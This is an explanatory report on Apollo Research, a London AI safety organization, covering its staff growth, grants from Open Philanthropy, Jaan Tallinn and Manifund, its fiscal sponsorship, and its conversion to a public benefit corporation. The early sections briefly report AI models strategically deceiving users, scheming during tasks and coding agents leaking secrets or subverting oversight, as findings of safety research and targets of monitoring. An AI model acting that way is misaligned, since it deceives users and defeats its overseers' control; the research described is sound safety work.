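# The funding, legal form and growth of Apollo Research

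## What Apollo Research is and how it has grown

Apollo Research is an AI safety organization in London that tests advanced AI models for deception. Its main concern is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing aligned. *About Apollo* gives the organization's aim as securing frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable ones, "across development, deployment, and governance". Apollo began in May 2023 as a project inside Rethink Priorities, a US research charity that served as its fiscal sponsor, taking in donations and handling legal and staff matters for it. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests.

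Much of Apollo Research's work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. For the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the staff built a demonstration in which a language model under pressure strategically deceived its users (Apollo Research, 2024, first-year review). In 2024 they tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release and published a paper reporting that several frontier models were capable of scheming in the course of a task. In its *18-month update* (2024), the organization concluded that, given this result, developers could no longer argue in general that their models were unable to scheme, and it recommended monitoring the written reasoning of the most capable models for signs of scheming. Its tests have since contributed to the system cards (safety reports that accompany a new model) of OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's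 Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, according to *Marius Hobbhahn*, Foresight Institute's profile of Apollo's chief executive.

Apollo also advises governments. In 2024 its staff met officials of the EU's AI Office, US Senate staffers and Singapore's media and technology regulator. Its sponsor, Rethink Priorities, had to declare these meetings as lobbying in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025). Hobbhahn testified before the US Senate in 2026. Apollo's newest line of work is a software product called Watcher, which monitors AI agents that write and run code.

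Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo and has run it from the start. Chris Akin, the chief operating officer, was also on the founding team. Charlotte Stix is chief governance officer and Alexander Meinke is head of research. Lee Sharkey, a co-founder who led research strategy early on, had left by June 2025.

Apollo's funding has come in several forms. A grant is a gift for a stated purpose, with no repayment or ownership in return. In a regrant, a platform such as Manifund gives a budget to an individual, the regrantor, who awards it to projects of their choice. A contract pays for a specified piece of work, as when the UK's AI Safety Institute hired Apollo to build deception evaluations. An equity investment buys a share of a company, and Apollo raised money this way in the seed round it disclosed when it announced its change to a PBC (Apollo Research, 2026).

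### Staff numbers

Apollo Research named eight people in its founding announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum and called this an unusually large team to start with. Only six were at work, because Beren Millidge had left on good terms for another opportunity, according to a note beside the name, and Jérémy Scheurer was to join a few months later. The six were Hobbhahn, Sharkey, Akin, the research scientists Lucius Bushnaq and Mikita Balesni, and the lead engineer, Dan Braun.

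By July 2023 Apollo had seven people, six technical staff and Akin. It gave that count in *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, an appeal for funding on Manifund. In the discussion below the appeal, Apollo said it would likely have 15 to 30 people by June 2024 if it had the funds.

Some readers of the appeal thought this might be too fast. Evan Hubinger, a regrantor who had mentored Hobbhahn and was giving Apollo money, warned against expanding the headcount too quickly. Another commenter, Anton Makiievskyi, called the pace his biggest concern but admitted he had no way of judging it. Apollo replied that in its case growing too slowly was the bigger danger. It had more experiments planned than people to run them, several of the staff had worked together before, and some had already supervised others. It added that it could postpone the next hiring round if the team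 grew too fast, but could not quickly fix a shortage of staff because a round took about three months from advertisement to first day.

The outcome was at the bottom of the forecast range. In its May 2024 review, Apollo Research reported growing from 7 to 15 full-time equivalents (FTE) in about eight months. Two half-time employees count as one FTE, so Apollo could have had slightly more than 15 people, but hardly 30. The forecast depended on funding, and Apollo wrote that limited funding had held it back. It said it could not make offers quickly enough or with enough certainty, nor match candidates' salary expectations, and some candidates took jobs in industry.

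Apollo's own account gives little support to the worry that it overextended itself. It reported that new employees typically contributed to core projects within a week or two. The mistakes it listed were taking on research projects with too wide a scope, appointing official advisors too late, and being too secretive about its early research. It also complained about how much time its leaders spent on fundraising. Apollo was reviewing itself for donors, so it had reasons to present its growth as orderly, though it was fairly frank about other problems.

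Five more full-time employees joined in the second half of 2024, which would bring the earlier total of 15 to about 20 by December. This is an upper estimate because Apollo Research did not say whether anyone had left.

No dated staff total for 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. The public team page opens with eight names and a button to view the rest, so those eight don't indicate the total. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gives a staff figure only for the San Francisco office. Tech Nation's *Apollo Research* lists 11 to 50 employees, and Welcome to the Jungle's *Research Scientist / Engineer, Apollo Research* lists 21 to 100. These ranges overlap between 21 and 50, but they are undated and too wide to show how much Apollo has grown since 2024.

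### From interpretability to monitoring

The make-up of Apollo's staff has changed more clearly than its size. Apollo started with two research arms. One built behavioral evaluations, which look at what a model does, and the other worked on interpretability, which studies a neural network's internals to understand how it computes its outputs. Apollo wanted both because it expected that sufficiently capable models would fool any purely behavioral test, and that evaluators would then need to examine the models' internals too.

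The team spent about nine months on a new theoretical framework for interpretability and a related technique, the Local Interaction Basis, and got mostly negative results. Apollo later judged that it had moved to large models before it was sure the method worked on toy ones. It had also kept its interpretability work private for the first six months, for fear of helping others build more capable AI, and found that the lack of outside feedback was a bigger drawback than it had expected.

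By December 2024 the team had moved on to a different method, which tries to break a network's parameters into a small set of simple subnetworks, and had encouraging results on toy models. Apollo argued that most interpretability research followed directions that frontier companies were also pursuing, and that the field needed an organization outside those companies to improve the methods and look for flaws in them. Apollo now wanted to be that organization and was looking for a large funder to support it.

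Sharkey signed that update as chief strategy officer. About six months later, in a copy from June 2025, Sharkey's forum profile, *Lee Sharkey*, read "Goodfire (London). Formerly cofounded Apollo Research." Goodfire is an interpretability company. MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, a biography from a mentoring program for AI safety researchers, confirms the move and credits Sharkey's team with work on parameter decomposition, an approach Apollo had been developing. Neither profile gives a reason for the departure, so connecting it with Apollo's search for a funder would be a guess. MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq* lists Bushnaq, from Apollo's founding team, as a joint mentor with Sharkey, but this does not establish that Bushnaq also left Apollo.

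Apollo Research's May 2026 update described teams for scheming research, monitoring and governance, but none for interpretability. On the monitoring team, researchers build monitors to catch failures by coding agents, from leaking secrets to subverting oversight. The team's product half turns these monitors into a product called Watcher and passes what it learns from real deployments back to the researchers.

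Some of this shift started among the evaluators. In a job advertisement, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, Apollo says that effort is moving towards monitoring AI agents in use, because agents can now work on their own for longer. The separate product arm, which came with the change to a PBC, has brought in a different kind of job. In an undated hiring post, Apollo advertised for an engineering manager, a full-stack engineer, a product security engineer and a "forward deployed" engineer. These are software company roles, and the 2023 plans included nothing like them.

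By May 2026 Apollo had also moved evaluations to second place in its research agenda, behind what it calls the science of scheming. It reasoned that testing today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. Its researchers therefore want to know whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether attempts to train those preferences away will fail. One project asks whether misalignment gets worse as developers use more reinforcement learning (training by reward) on long tasks. Apollo still runs evaluation campaigns, partly because it needs to observe many frontier models to distinguish general patterns from one model's quirks.

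The governance team focuses on loss of control over AI, companies' internal use of their own models, and the automation of AI research. Stix led the chapter on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Offices

Apollo first worked from a co-working space in Whitechapel, in east London, where a journalist met Hobbhahn to interview him for Prospect's *Can we make AI safe*. Tristan Hume, another Manifund regrantor, expected that a London organization could hire talented people who would struggle to get a US visa.

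The San Francisco office followed in 2026. It had three people in May, and Apollo wanted more than ten there by the end of the year. Whether it has reached that number is not public.

Apollo also planned to open an office in Washington in June 2026, in response to growing interest from the US government. Staff there were to work on what scheming and loss of control mean for government procurement and national security. There is no clear sign that the office opened. The history on Apollo's website, which was carrying blog posts from November 2026, mentions San Francisco but not Washington. The hiring post refers to "both offices, London and San Francisco", but it is undated and could be from before June. This is thin evidence either way, since a page about research jobs might easily leave out a small policy office.

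### Spending in the filed accounts

No annual budget for Apollo is public. Its first-year review reported that it kept within 2% of its budget over two quarters, and it also reported keeping within 3% in each of the first three quarters of 2024. These percentages are evidence of careful planning, but they don't show how large the budget is.

Rethink Priorities, Apollo's former sponsor, reported in its *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025) that it held $1,938,314 reserved for Apollo on December 31, 2024. That was the largest balance among its eight listed projects and about 30% of their total. The accounts show only what Apollo had left, not what it spent, because the charity treats a sponsored project as one of its own programs when it legally owns the project's funds and has the final say over their use. Its totals therefore include the project's salaries,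 rent and travel without listing them separately.

The tax return sets an upper limit. Rethink Priorities put the direct costs of all the projects it supported in 2024 at $6.4 million, and their combined staff at 39 by the end of the year. The ten projects included Epoch, a well-funded AI research group. The costs were close to the $6.45 million Rethink Priorities had forecast when it advertised for new projects to sponsor.

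Individual pay is the only Apollo expense that the return itemizes. In 2024, Stix received $183,214 plus $2,494 in other compensation, and Sharkey received $133,413 plus $13,614 in other compensation. In 2023, Apollo said its salaries were two to ten times lower than those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

In its Manifund appeal, Apollo Research put the yearly cost of a technical employee at $150,000 to $250,000, including computing power and overheads. At that rate, 15 to 20 staff would cost roughly $2.3 million to $5 million a year. The balance of $1.94 million at the end of 2024 suggests that spending was in the lower part of that range. Apollo said that over the second half of the year it had, on average, enough money to keep operating for nine months. If the $1.94 million was all it had and would have lasted nine months, it was spending about $2.6 million a year. Both assumptions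 are shaky, because the nine months is an average and not a year-end figure, and Apollo may have held money elsewhere. Even so, spending was probably well short of the $5 million to $7 million that Apollo had told donors it could use productively in its first year.

The sponsor's figures stop at the end of 2024. By then Apollo had its own US nonprofit, the Apollo Research AI Foundation, but no spending figures from the foundation or the new company appear to be public.

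## Grants and public appeals for donations

Most of Apollo's known donations came from Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. A 2023 appeal on Manifund raised a smaller amount. Apollo has not published a full list of its donors, so most of the available information comes from the donors themselves.

### Open Philanthropy

In June 2023, the month after Apollo's launch, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,535,480 for startup costs. It expected Apollo to study how to evaluate the safety of AI models, with a focus on interpretability and detecting deception, and to do some governance research. A second grant, of $2,178,700, followed in May 2024 for general support, which meant Apollo could decide how to spend the money. Open Philanthropy now described Apollo as a developer of evaluations and listed interpretability after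 capability evaluations among Apollo's areas of focus.

Both notices are a few sentences long. They place the grants in Open Philanthropy's program on risks from advanced AI, but they don't say who made the decision or how the amounts were chosen. The uneven sums suggest that they were based on a budget, though neither notice includes one. No later grant to Apollo from Open Philanthropy, under its old or new name, appears to be public.

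### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Tallinn's money reached Apollo mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises wealthy donors on how much to give each applicant. In SFF's round for the second half of 2023, six recommenders judged applications for two funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Each recommender stated how valuable each further dollar would be to each applicant. A recommender might think that Apollo's first $200,000 would do a lot of good and the next $200,000 much less. SFF's software then took the recommenders in turn and put money where each of them valued it most. The recommenders discussed the results and revised their numbers. The funders decided how far to defer to each recommender and could change the amounts at the end.

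SFF says this process tends to favor applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone likes moderately, so a grant to Apollo does not prove that the whole group rated it highly.

An applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) that needs money before a round ends may get a speculation grant. About 40 people have budgets for making these grants, and a person's budget grows if the next round's recommenders think well of the grants that person chose. According to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, SFF deducts the early money from whatever the round recommends. If an organization has already received $50,000 and the round recommends $120,000, it gets another $70,000. If the round recommends only $30,000, it keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more.

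Apollo had about $500,000 in speculation grants by July 2023, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) grant round was still open. SFF later recommended $490,000 for Apollo and recorded a speculation grant of the same size, so the recommendation was for money Apollo already had, not additional funding.

According to the announcement, Tallinn also gave $115,331 in the same round through Survival and Flourishing Corp, a related company, and $277,169 through Lightspeed Grants, a program with different recommenders that ran at the same time. With the $490,000, his grants total $882,500, all for general support. The Future of Life Institute did not give Apollo any money.

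The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) running list of recommendations has a lower figure for this round, $643,000. The $239,500 difference equals the first of Lightspeed's two payments to Apollo. Several other organizations' entries are also short by their first Lightspeed payment, so the difference appears to come from how SFF compiled the list and not from a correction to Apollo's grant.

The list shows $251,000 for 2024, again from Tallinn and for general support. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the six recommenders on the main track recommended $224,000 of this. They included the blogger Scott Alexander and Benjamin Todd, and some of the others were anonymous. A simulated recommender that averages everyone's valuations added $26,000, and the remaining $1,000 is due to rounding. Two specialized tracks, on fairness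 and freedom, recommended nothing for Apollo. The total includes a $10,000 speculation grant.

In 2023 and 2024, then, "SFF" and "Tallinn" are two names for the same money. SFF worked out the amounts and Tallinn paid them.

Apollo is not on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) list for 2025. In the 2026 round, SFF recommended $315,000 for Apollo. Only $9,000 of that was from Jaan Tallinn, whom SFF had named as the funder when it invited applications. The other $306,000 was from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune has also been the main source of Open Philanthropy's money.

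The 2026 grant, made to the new company, Apollo Research PBC, also has a narrower purpose. It supports "AI scheming and governance work", which does not include the company's software product. This is consistent with Apollo Research's statement in January 2026 that philanthropy would continue to fund part of its governance work and some of its research.

Tallinn's $9,000 was far less than the $775,000 or more that SFF recommended from him in the same round for METR, a nonprofit that also tests frontier models. In the 2024 round, METR had received $204,000, less than Apollo. Apollo's change to a for-profit company with outside investors could explain the reversal, or Moskovitz's contribution may have left less for Tallinn to cover. SFF's list doesn't include reasons for individual grants.

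### The Manifund appeal of July 2023

Apollo asked for about $600,000 on Manifund to hire three researchers or engineers, at $150,000 to $250,000 each for a year. One would join the evaluations team, one the interpretability team and one either team. Apollo hoped they would start by early in the fourth quarter of 2023.

Two regrantors supplied nearly all the money raised. Tristan Hume gave $200,000 and Evan Hubinger gave $100,000. Both wanted to fund Apollo, but Hume preferred it more strongly to the other projects, so they agreed on this split beforehand. Hubinger thought $300,000 was a reasonable amount for starting operations, ideally with other funders contributing too.

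Hubinger wrote that an ideal agenda for a new alignment organization would look much like Apollo's, and was mainly attracted by its combination of tests for deception and interpretability. Hubinger also trusted Hobbhahn, a former mentee, to carry it out, and declared the connection as a conflict of interest. Hume, who declared no conflict in the comment, had also met Hobbhahn and Sharkey, and pointed out that their published research had contributed to Anthropic's work on dictionary learning, a way of breaking a network's activity into understandable parts. Hume also thought that a group outside the big companies could make progress in these fields because the work did not need much computing power.

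Besides the pace of hiring, Hubinger worried that a small lab might not get access to the most advanced models, and that its staff might then do more good working on safety inside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Access proved less of an obstacle than Hubinger feared, at least at OpenAI, which let Apollo test o1 before its release the following year.

Marcus Abramovitch, who coordinated with Hume and Hubinger on the grant, thought Apollo would be "very hard to beat" and might be able to use more than $20 million a year within four years. He had reservations about coordination and about cost, since Apollo was expensive per person compared with other projects on Manifund. Apollo replied that its figure covered computing, pensions, insurance, travel, visas and office space, which independent researchers usually leave out of their applications. It also said that its total budget per person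 was $200,000 a year, less than the starting salary for many technical jobs at safety organizations in the San Francisco Bay Area. This comparison is fair but limited, because it sets London costs against Bay Area salaries.

Abramovitch did not understand why SFF and Open Philanthropy hadn't funded Apollo in full. One guess was that they were afraid of seeding another "AI accelerator", a company that ends up speeding up AI development. Apollo answered that it trained no models, so becoming an accelerator would take a lot of effort, and that it had a policy of withholding dangerous findings. Abramovitch's other guess was that the big funders wanted to save their money and let others pay. Apollo's account gave this some support: several funders had assumed someone else had already filled the funding gap, or had wanted to give less because they expected others to give more.

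Nobody in the discussion knew how much Apollo should receive in total. Abramovitch suspected there was a limit to what it should take in its first year but could not name a figure, and worried that without one the leaders would spend too much time raising money. Apollo said only that its target was "not infinite" and that it had obvious uses for more money. In response to the worry about growing too fast, it also argued that many new evaluation groups would soon appear that did not care about catastrophic risk, and that it wanted several of the leading groups to care.

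Austin Chen of Manifund, playing devil's advocate, expected SFF and others to fund Apollo anyway and suggested that regrantors might do more good as the first donors to individuals and brand-new groups. Apollo mostly agreed and said it hoped that larger funders or aligned investors would soon cover all its needs. But it said that nobody had yet paid for these three posts and that it could fill them quickly.

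Chen also asked Apollo to publish at least the total it had raised and the names of any donors who didn't mind being named. In the appeal, Apollo had written that "for various reasons" it could not give a detailed public list of funders, though it might say more in private. After checking with its biggest funders, it disclosed about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and about $500,000 in SFF speculation grants. A few unnamed funders had given less than $200,000 in total. If these figures are right, the unnamed funders gave less than a tenth of the money raised by then.

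Manifund's ledger records gifts of $200,000, $100,000, $9,999 and $250, followed by a withdrawal of the full $310,249. This was about half of what Apollo had asked for, and would pay for one and a half of the three posts for a year at $200,000 per person. It was the largest grant Manifund had made up to then.

Apollo later told its Manifund donors little about how it had spent their money. It referred them to its one-year review, which covers all of Apollo's work and does not single out any project that Manifund paid for. Apollo eventually closed the appeal "after forgetting about it for a long time" and linked to the 18-month update.

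### What Apollo said it needed

Apollo's public estimates of its needs vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Date | What Apollo asked for or said it could use | What it already had |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | $1.4 million to close its first-year gap; up to $7–10 million more than it had | "Starter funding", amount not given |
| July 2023 | About $600,000 for three hires; could spend $5–7 million in the first year and $10–20 million in the second | Up to about $2.2 million, enough for the current team for about a year |
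| May 2024 | "More room for funding", no amount given | A target of at least six months' costs |
| December 2024 | Recurring commitments of at least $1 million | About nine months' costs on average |

The $1.4 million in the launch announcement was the shortfall in Apollo Research's first-year budget. The larger figure was the most Apollo thought it could use well on top of its existing funds. Apollo first put this at $4 million to $6 million, then raised it on June 4 after changing its hiring plans. The July estimates were for annual spending.

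By July Apollo had enough money to keep its existing team for about a year, so it had probably closed its basic funding gap, but it couldn't afford to grow as fast as it wanted. The disclosed grants for its first year come to about $2.7 million, roughly half of the lower estimate of $5 million. This total excludes Open Philanthropy's second grant, which came at the very end of that year. In the Manifund discussion Apollo had compared itself with Redwood Research, another AI safety lab, which it said had started with $10 million and received another $10 million a year later. Unlike Apollo, Redwood aimed to pay salaries competitive with those of big technology companies.

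Apollo also wanted a longer runway, the time an organization can keep operating on the money it holds. In July 2023 it argued that more than ten months of runway would make planning easier and help it hire experienced people, who are often unwilling to join an organization that might soon run out of money. A year after its launch, Apollo aimed never to fall below six months. Its runway averaged nine months in the second half of 2024, which was above that minimum but less than it had wanted in 2023.

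Apollo Research's runway was probably short because its large grants came one at a time. By its own account it kept close to its budget, so overspending doesn't explain the shortage. The only gifts of more than $1 million on record are two from Open Philanthropy, which did not promise in either grant notice to renew them. This helps explain why Apollo asked in December 2024 for recurring commitments of more than $1 million instead of a fixed total.

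Fundraising also continued to take up its leaders' time. In December Apollo named it as the challenge it had been unable to resolve and said it had taken time from technical work and management. Abramovitch had expected this in 2023. Hiring had improved since the first year, when Apollo lost candidates to industry. In the second half of 2024 its first-choice candidates accepted every offer, although it still wanted to pay "less uncompetitive salaries".

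Apollo Research's May 2026 general update contains no appeal for donations and no figures for the company's budget or runway. By then the company had raised money from venture investors.

### Adding up the disclosed grants

| Donor | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | June 2023 | $1,535,480 |
| Manifund regrantors and other donors | 2023 | $310,249 |
| Jaan Tallinn, through SFF, Lightspeed Grants and Survival and Flourishing Corp | Second half of 2023 | $882,500 |
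| Open Philanthropy | May 2024 | $2,178,700 |
| Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | 2024 | $251,000 |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | 2026 | $315,000 |

The grants from 2023 and 2024 total about $5.16 million, or about $4.92 million using the lower figure on SFF's running list, which leaves out the first Lightspeed payment. Open Philanthropy gave 72% of the $5.16 million and Tallinn 22%, so Apollo's known philanthropic income depended heavily on two donors. The 2026 grant brings the total to about $5.47 million.

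Apollo almost certainly received more than this. In May 2024 it counted seven philanthropic sources, but the public record identifies only Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and the Manifund donors. Up to four could be missing, depending on whether Apollo counted Tallinn's different channels and the individual regrantors separately. In December 2024 it referred to "numerous foundations and donors" and said that a large philanthropic donor had commissioned it to design a program to support interpretability research, but did not name the donor or mention a fee. The total also leaves out commercial contracts, the seed round, and a December 2025 grant from the AI Safety Fund, whose backers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, include Tallinn and several frontier developers. The SFF part of the total could be too high, because SFF publishes recommendations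 and warned in 2024 that some grants might not go through.

At Apollo's own figure of $200,000 per person per year, the $5.16 million in disclosed grants would pay for about 26 people for a year. Apollo's reported headcounts suggest that it had used about 20 person-years by the end of 2024, with seven people for the first four months, an average of 11 for the next eight, and an average of 17 or 18 for the last seven. That would have cost about $4 million and left about $1.2 million. Rethink Priorities was holding $1.94 million for Apollo at the time, so about $0.8 million would have had to come from unnamed donors or contracts.

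This result depends heavily on the cost per person. At $150,000, the bottom of Apollo's range, the disclosed grants alone would more than account for the balance. At $250,000, Apollo would have needed about $1.8 million from elsewhere. All three calculations assume that Apollo had received the 2023 and 2024 grants in full by December 2024. If Open Philanthropy was paying its second grant in installments, Apollo's other income must have been larger.

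## From sponsored project to public benefit corporation

Apollo had no charitable status of its own when it started, so a gift to Apollo was legally a gift to Rethink Priorities, its fiscal sponsor. Apollo expected to leave the sponsorship within a year, but it took more than two and a half years. Apollo set up a US nonprofit before it decided to become a company.

### How the sponsorship worked

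Donors in the United States paid Rethink Priorities by card, bank transfer, stock or cryptocurrency and sent an email earmarking the money for Apollo. They could deduct the gift from their taxable income. Apollo Research told donors on its donation page that the sponsor would assign it 100% of their money. Donors in Britain and Canada, and Germans giving more than €20,000, paid through intermediaries that could get them tax relief in their own countries.

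In a post inviting new projects to apply for 2024, Rethink Priorities said that the founders of projects it sponsored kept "autonomy and decision-making authority". The charity provided fiduciary oversight, meaning it had to make sure the money went to charitable purposes. It could hire a project's staff as its own employees, through its US or UK entities or through an agent in other countries. It could also run payroll, sign contracts, keep the books and apply for visas. Projects had to follow its policies on harassment and conflicts of interest.

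The services varied by project, but Rethink Priorities employed at least some of Apollo's staff, since it reported Stix's and Sharkey's pay in its tax return. It also answered to the US tax authorities for Apollo's activities, including the meetings with officials that it declared as lobbying. It would coordinate grant applications but would not write them or speak to funders on a project's behalf, so Apollo's leaders still had to do most of their own fundraising.

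Rethink Priorities charged a fee for this work but did not publish the rate. It is unclear how the fee fits with the promise that Apollo would get 100% of each donation, though the charity may have charged it to Apollo's budget afterwards. US sponsors commonly charge 5% to 10%. If Apollo was spending about $2.6 million a year in late 2024, that would have been $130,000 to $260,000 a year, roughly the cost of one researcher.

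### Changing plans

In its launch post of May 2023, Apollo Research said it intended to leave its sponsor after 6 to 12 months. It was considering becoming a nonprofit or a limited for-profit, such as a public benefit corporation. The choice would depend on how much philanthropic money it could get and whether it could find a product that made money and also increased safety. It wrote that, ideally, philanthropic or public sources would fund it completely, which would keep its financial incentives in line with safety.

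Two months later, in its Manifund appeal, Apollo Research said it would become a PBC within a year to grow faster and widen its sources of funding. It said it would consider private investors who shared its aims if evaluations looked profitable and donations fell short. Abramovitch was one of its warmest supporters in the discussion of the appeal, but would have preferred a nonprofit to a company selling audits, and thought that funding in the first few years would be pivotal.

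Apollo Research did not form a PBC that year. Instead, the Apollo Research AI Foundation gained US nonprofit status in the last quarter of 2024. That December, Apollo Research said it would leave its sponsor in the next quarter, and expected this to bring more autonomy, lower costs and governance suited to its needs. In the same update, it appealed for long-term donations and did not mention a PBC. A donor could reasonably have concluded that Apollo was about to become an independent charity.

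Apollo seems to have missed this date too. A copy of its donation page from September 2025 still directed money to Rethink Priorities. The page may have been outdated, but in January 2026 Apollo announced that it was spinning off from its fiscal sponsor into a PBC, which suggests that the sponsorship had continued until then. Apollo did not explain the delay. Its chief executive, Hobbhahn, wrote in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), an essay published alongside the announcement, that Apollo had thought a good deal during 2025 about whether commercial incentives could serve safety. It may have put off the move until it had decided that question.

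Apollo also said that it had told foundations all along that it might become a PBC, and that it had discussed the possibility publicly since 2023. The two posts from 2023 confirm the public discussion, but there is no public record of what Apollo told foundations privately.

### Three legal entities

At least three entities have carried the Apollo name.

| Entity | Known | Not known |
|---|---|---|
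| Apollo Research AI Foundation | US nonprofit status since late 2024 | Its directors, its assets and whether it is still active |
| Apollo Research PBC | Announced in January 2026 | State and date of incorporation; text of its charter |
| Apollo Research AI Ltd | English company, number 15289159; sells Watcher | Its owner and its relationship to the PBC |

Searches found no register entry for the PBC or the Foundation. Britain has no legal form called a public benefit corporation, so the PBC is almost certainly American. Delaware is the most likely state, because most venture-backed startups incorporate there, but Apollo has not confirmed it.

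The date is also uncertain. The January announcement was titled "Apollo Research is becoming a PBC", but Apollo had already raised money from investors, bought intellectual property and appointed a director to the new board. It would have needed a company to do these things, so the PBC probably existed before the announcement. Apollo now writes on its website, "We are now a Public Benefit Corporation", but doesn't say when the move from the sponsor was complete.

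The English company is probably older than either of the others. Apollo Research's *Terms of Service* for Watcher name Apollo Research AI Ltd as the seller and give its company number. British company numbers run roughly in order of registration. An unrelated company with a slightly lower number dates from 26 October 2023, according to Verif·AI's *Apollo Power Ltd*, and another with a slightly higher number dates from 29 November, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for APOLLO AP46 LIMITED (15316208)*. Apollo's company therefore probably dates from November 2023, though it may have had a different name then.

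Watcher's customers contract with the English company under English law. The PBC would normally own this company, but the terms don't mention the PBC. Any duty to weigh a public benefit falls on the PBC's directors, and it affects the English company only if the PBC controls it.

### Buying the intellectual property

Apollo could not simply move its research tools from a charity into a company. US charities get tax exemptions on the condition that their assets don't enrich private owners. If a charity sold software worth $1 million to a company for $100,000, the company's shareholders would receive a $900,000 gift at the expense of donors and taxpayers. The charity could lose its exemption, and the tax authorities could charge any insider who benefited a tax of 25% of the excess benefit, and 200% if the insider did not return it.

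The danger is greatest when the same people can influence both the buyer and the seller. A charity can protect itself if board members with no stake in the deal approve it, rely on evidence such as an independent valuation, and record their reasons at the time. The tax authorities then have to show that the price was unfair.

In its January announcement, Apollo Research said it had hired "a leading external IP valuation firm" and bought the intellectual property at the assessed value. Apollo did not disclose the price, the name of the firm, what exactly it bought, or who approved the sale for the nonprofit. Those details matter because research code that has earned little so far is hard to value. Much of its value depends on forecasts of future sales, and a cautious forecast would have lowered the price the company paid.

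It is uncertain which nonprofit was the seller. Rethink Priorities owned Apollo's funds during the sponsorship and may also have owned its intellectual property. But Apollo referred only to "the non-profit entity" and said it had not settled the details of that entity's continuation. This fits the Foundation much better than Rethink Priorities, a large charity with many other projects.

When OpenAI restructured, its nonprofit received 26% of the new PBC, with the prospect of more if the company's value rose more than tenfold, according to *The OpenAI governance transition*. Apollo, by contrast, disclosed only a purchase. A fixed payment is safer for a charity if the company fails, but it gives the charity no vote in the company and nothing more if the company becomes very valuable.

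Apollo said it aimed to spend the nonprofit's remaining money in line with its mission, for example on building the field of evaluations, the science of scheming and the governance of loss of control. The company works on all three, so the nonprofit could end up paying it for research. That would be legal on fair terms, but someone independent would again have to check the terms. Apollo did not mention the nonprofit in its May 2026 update, and its *Our blog* page lists no later post about it through October 2026. US charities have to make their tax returns public, so the seller's return may eventually show the price.

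### Who controls the company

If Apollo incorporated in Delaware, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in its charter. The law gives none of these priority. Courts will generally accept a balance chosen by informed directors with no personal stake, unless no sensible person would approve it.

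Only shareholders, not past donors or the public, can sue to enforce this duty, and in a private company they must together hold at least 2% of the shares. The company must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years but doesn't have to publish the report. Holders of a majority of the shares can remove the public benefit from the charter if the board approves.

PBC status thus allows Apollo's directors to put safety ahead of profit, but little compels them to. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and a state attorney general can take its directors to court for neglecting its purpose. Critics of OpenAI's restructuring pointed to the same difference. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* describes how a duty to put OpenAI's mission first could become a duty to balance it against profit.

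Apollo added its own safeguard by reserving the third of its three board seats for a mission director, who must be independent of the company and its funders and has a special mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations. If the board grows to six, the sixth seat will also be for a mission director. The first appointee is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*. Apollo did not name the holders of the other two seats when it announced the appointment.

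Mission directors are a minority at every planned board size. The table is based on one vote per director, full attendance and majority voting.

| Seats on the board | Mission directors | Other directors needed to block a motion | Other directors needed to pass one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Kokotajlo can't block a motion that the other two directors support. On a board of six, two mission directors could block one with the support of one colleague, because a tie defeats a motion. But adding a fourth and fifth director would first reduce the mission directors' share of the board from a third to a fifth, and nothing Apollo has published obliges it to add the sixth seat.

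A director in the minority still has some influence. Under Delaware's default rules, a director can inspect the company's records, and a board can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing. Kokotajlo could therefore insist on a meeting and argue against a proposal, or resign in protest. But he could not block, for example, a sale of the company that the other directors and the shareholders wanted.

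Delaware also allows a charter to give particular directors extra votes or to require a mission director's consent for certain decisions. Apollo has not said whether its charter does either, or who can appoint and remove mission directors. By default shareholders elect and remove directors. If that applies at Apollo, investors and founders with a majority of the shares could replace a mission director who opposed them.

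Luthien, another AI safety organization that converted from a nonprofit to a PBC, cited Apollo's steps as a model but went further by letting a separate "Mission Guardian Entity" elect a director under its charter. Its founders' shares also carry seven times the usual votes. Luthien had not yet filled the director's seat, whereas Apollo already has someone in the role.

OpenAI's earlier structure was stricter than either. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes a nonprofit with undisputed control of the business, managers who had to put safety before profit, and caps on what investors and employees could earn. Apollo has announced neither nonprofit control nor a cap on returns. It said in January that it was still working on further governance mechanisms, but has not announced any since.

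### The arguments for and against a company

The main reason Apollo gave for becoming a public benefit corporation was that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It also expected frontier safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

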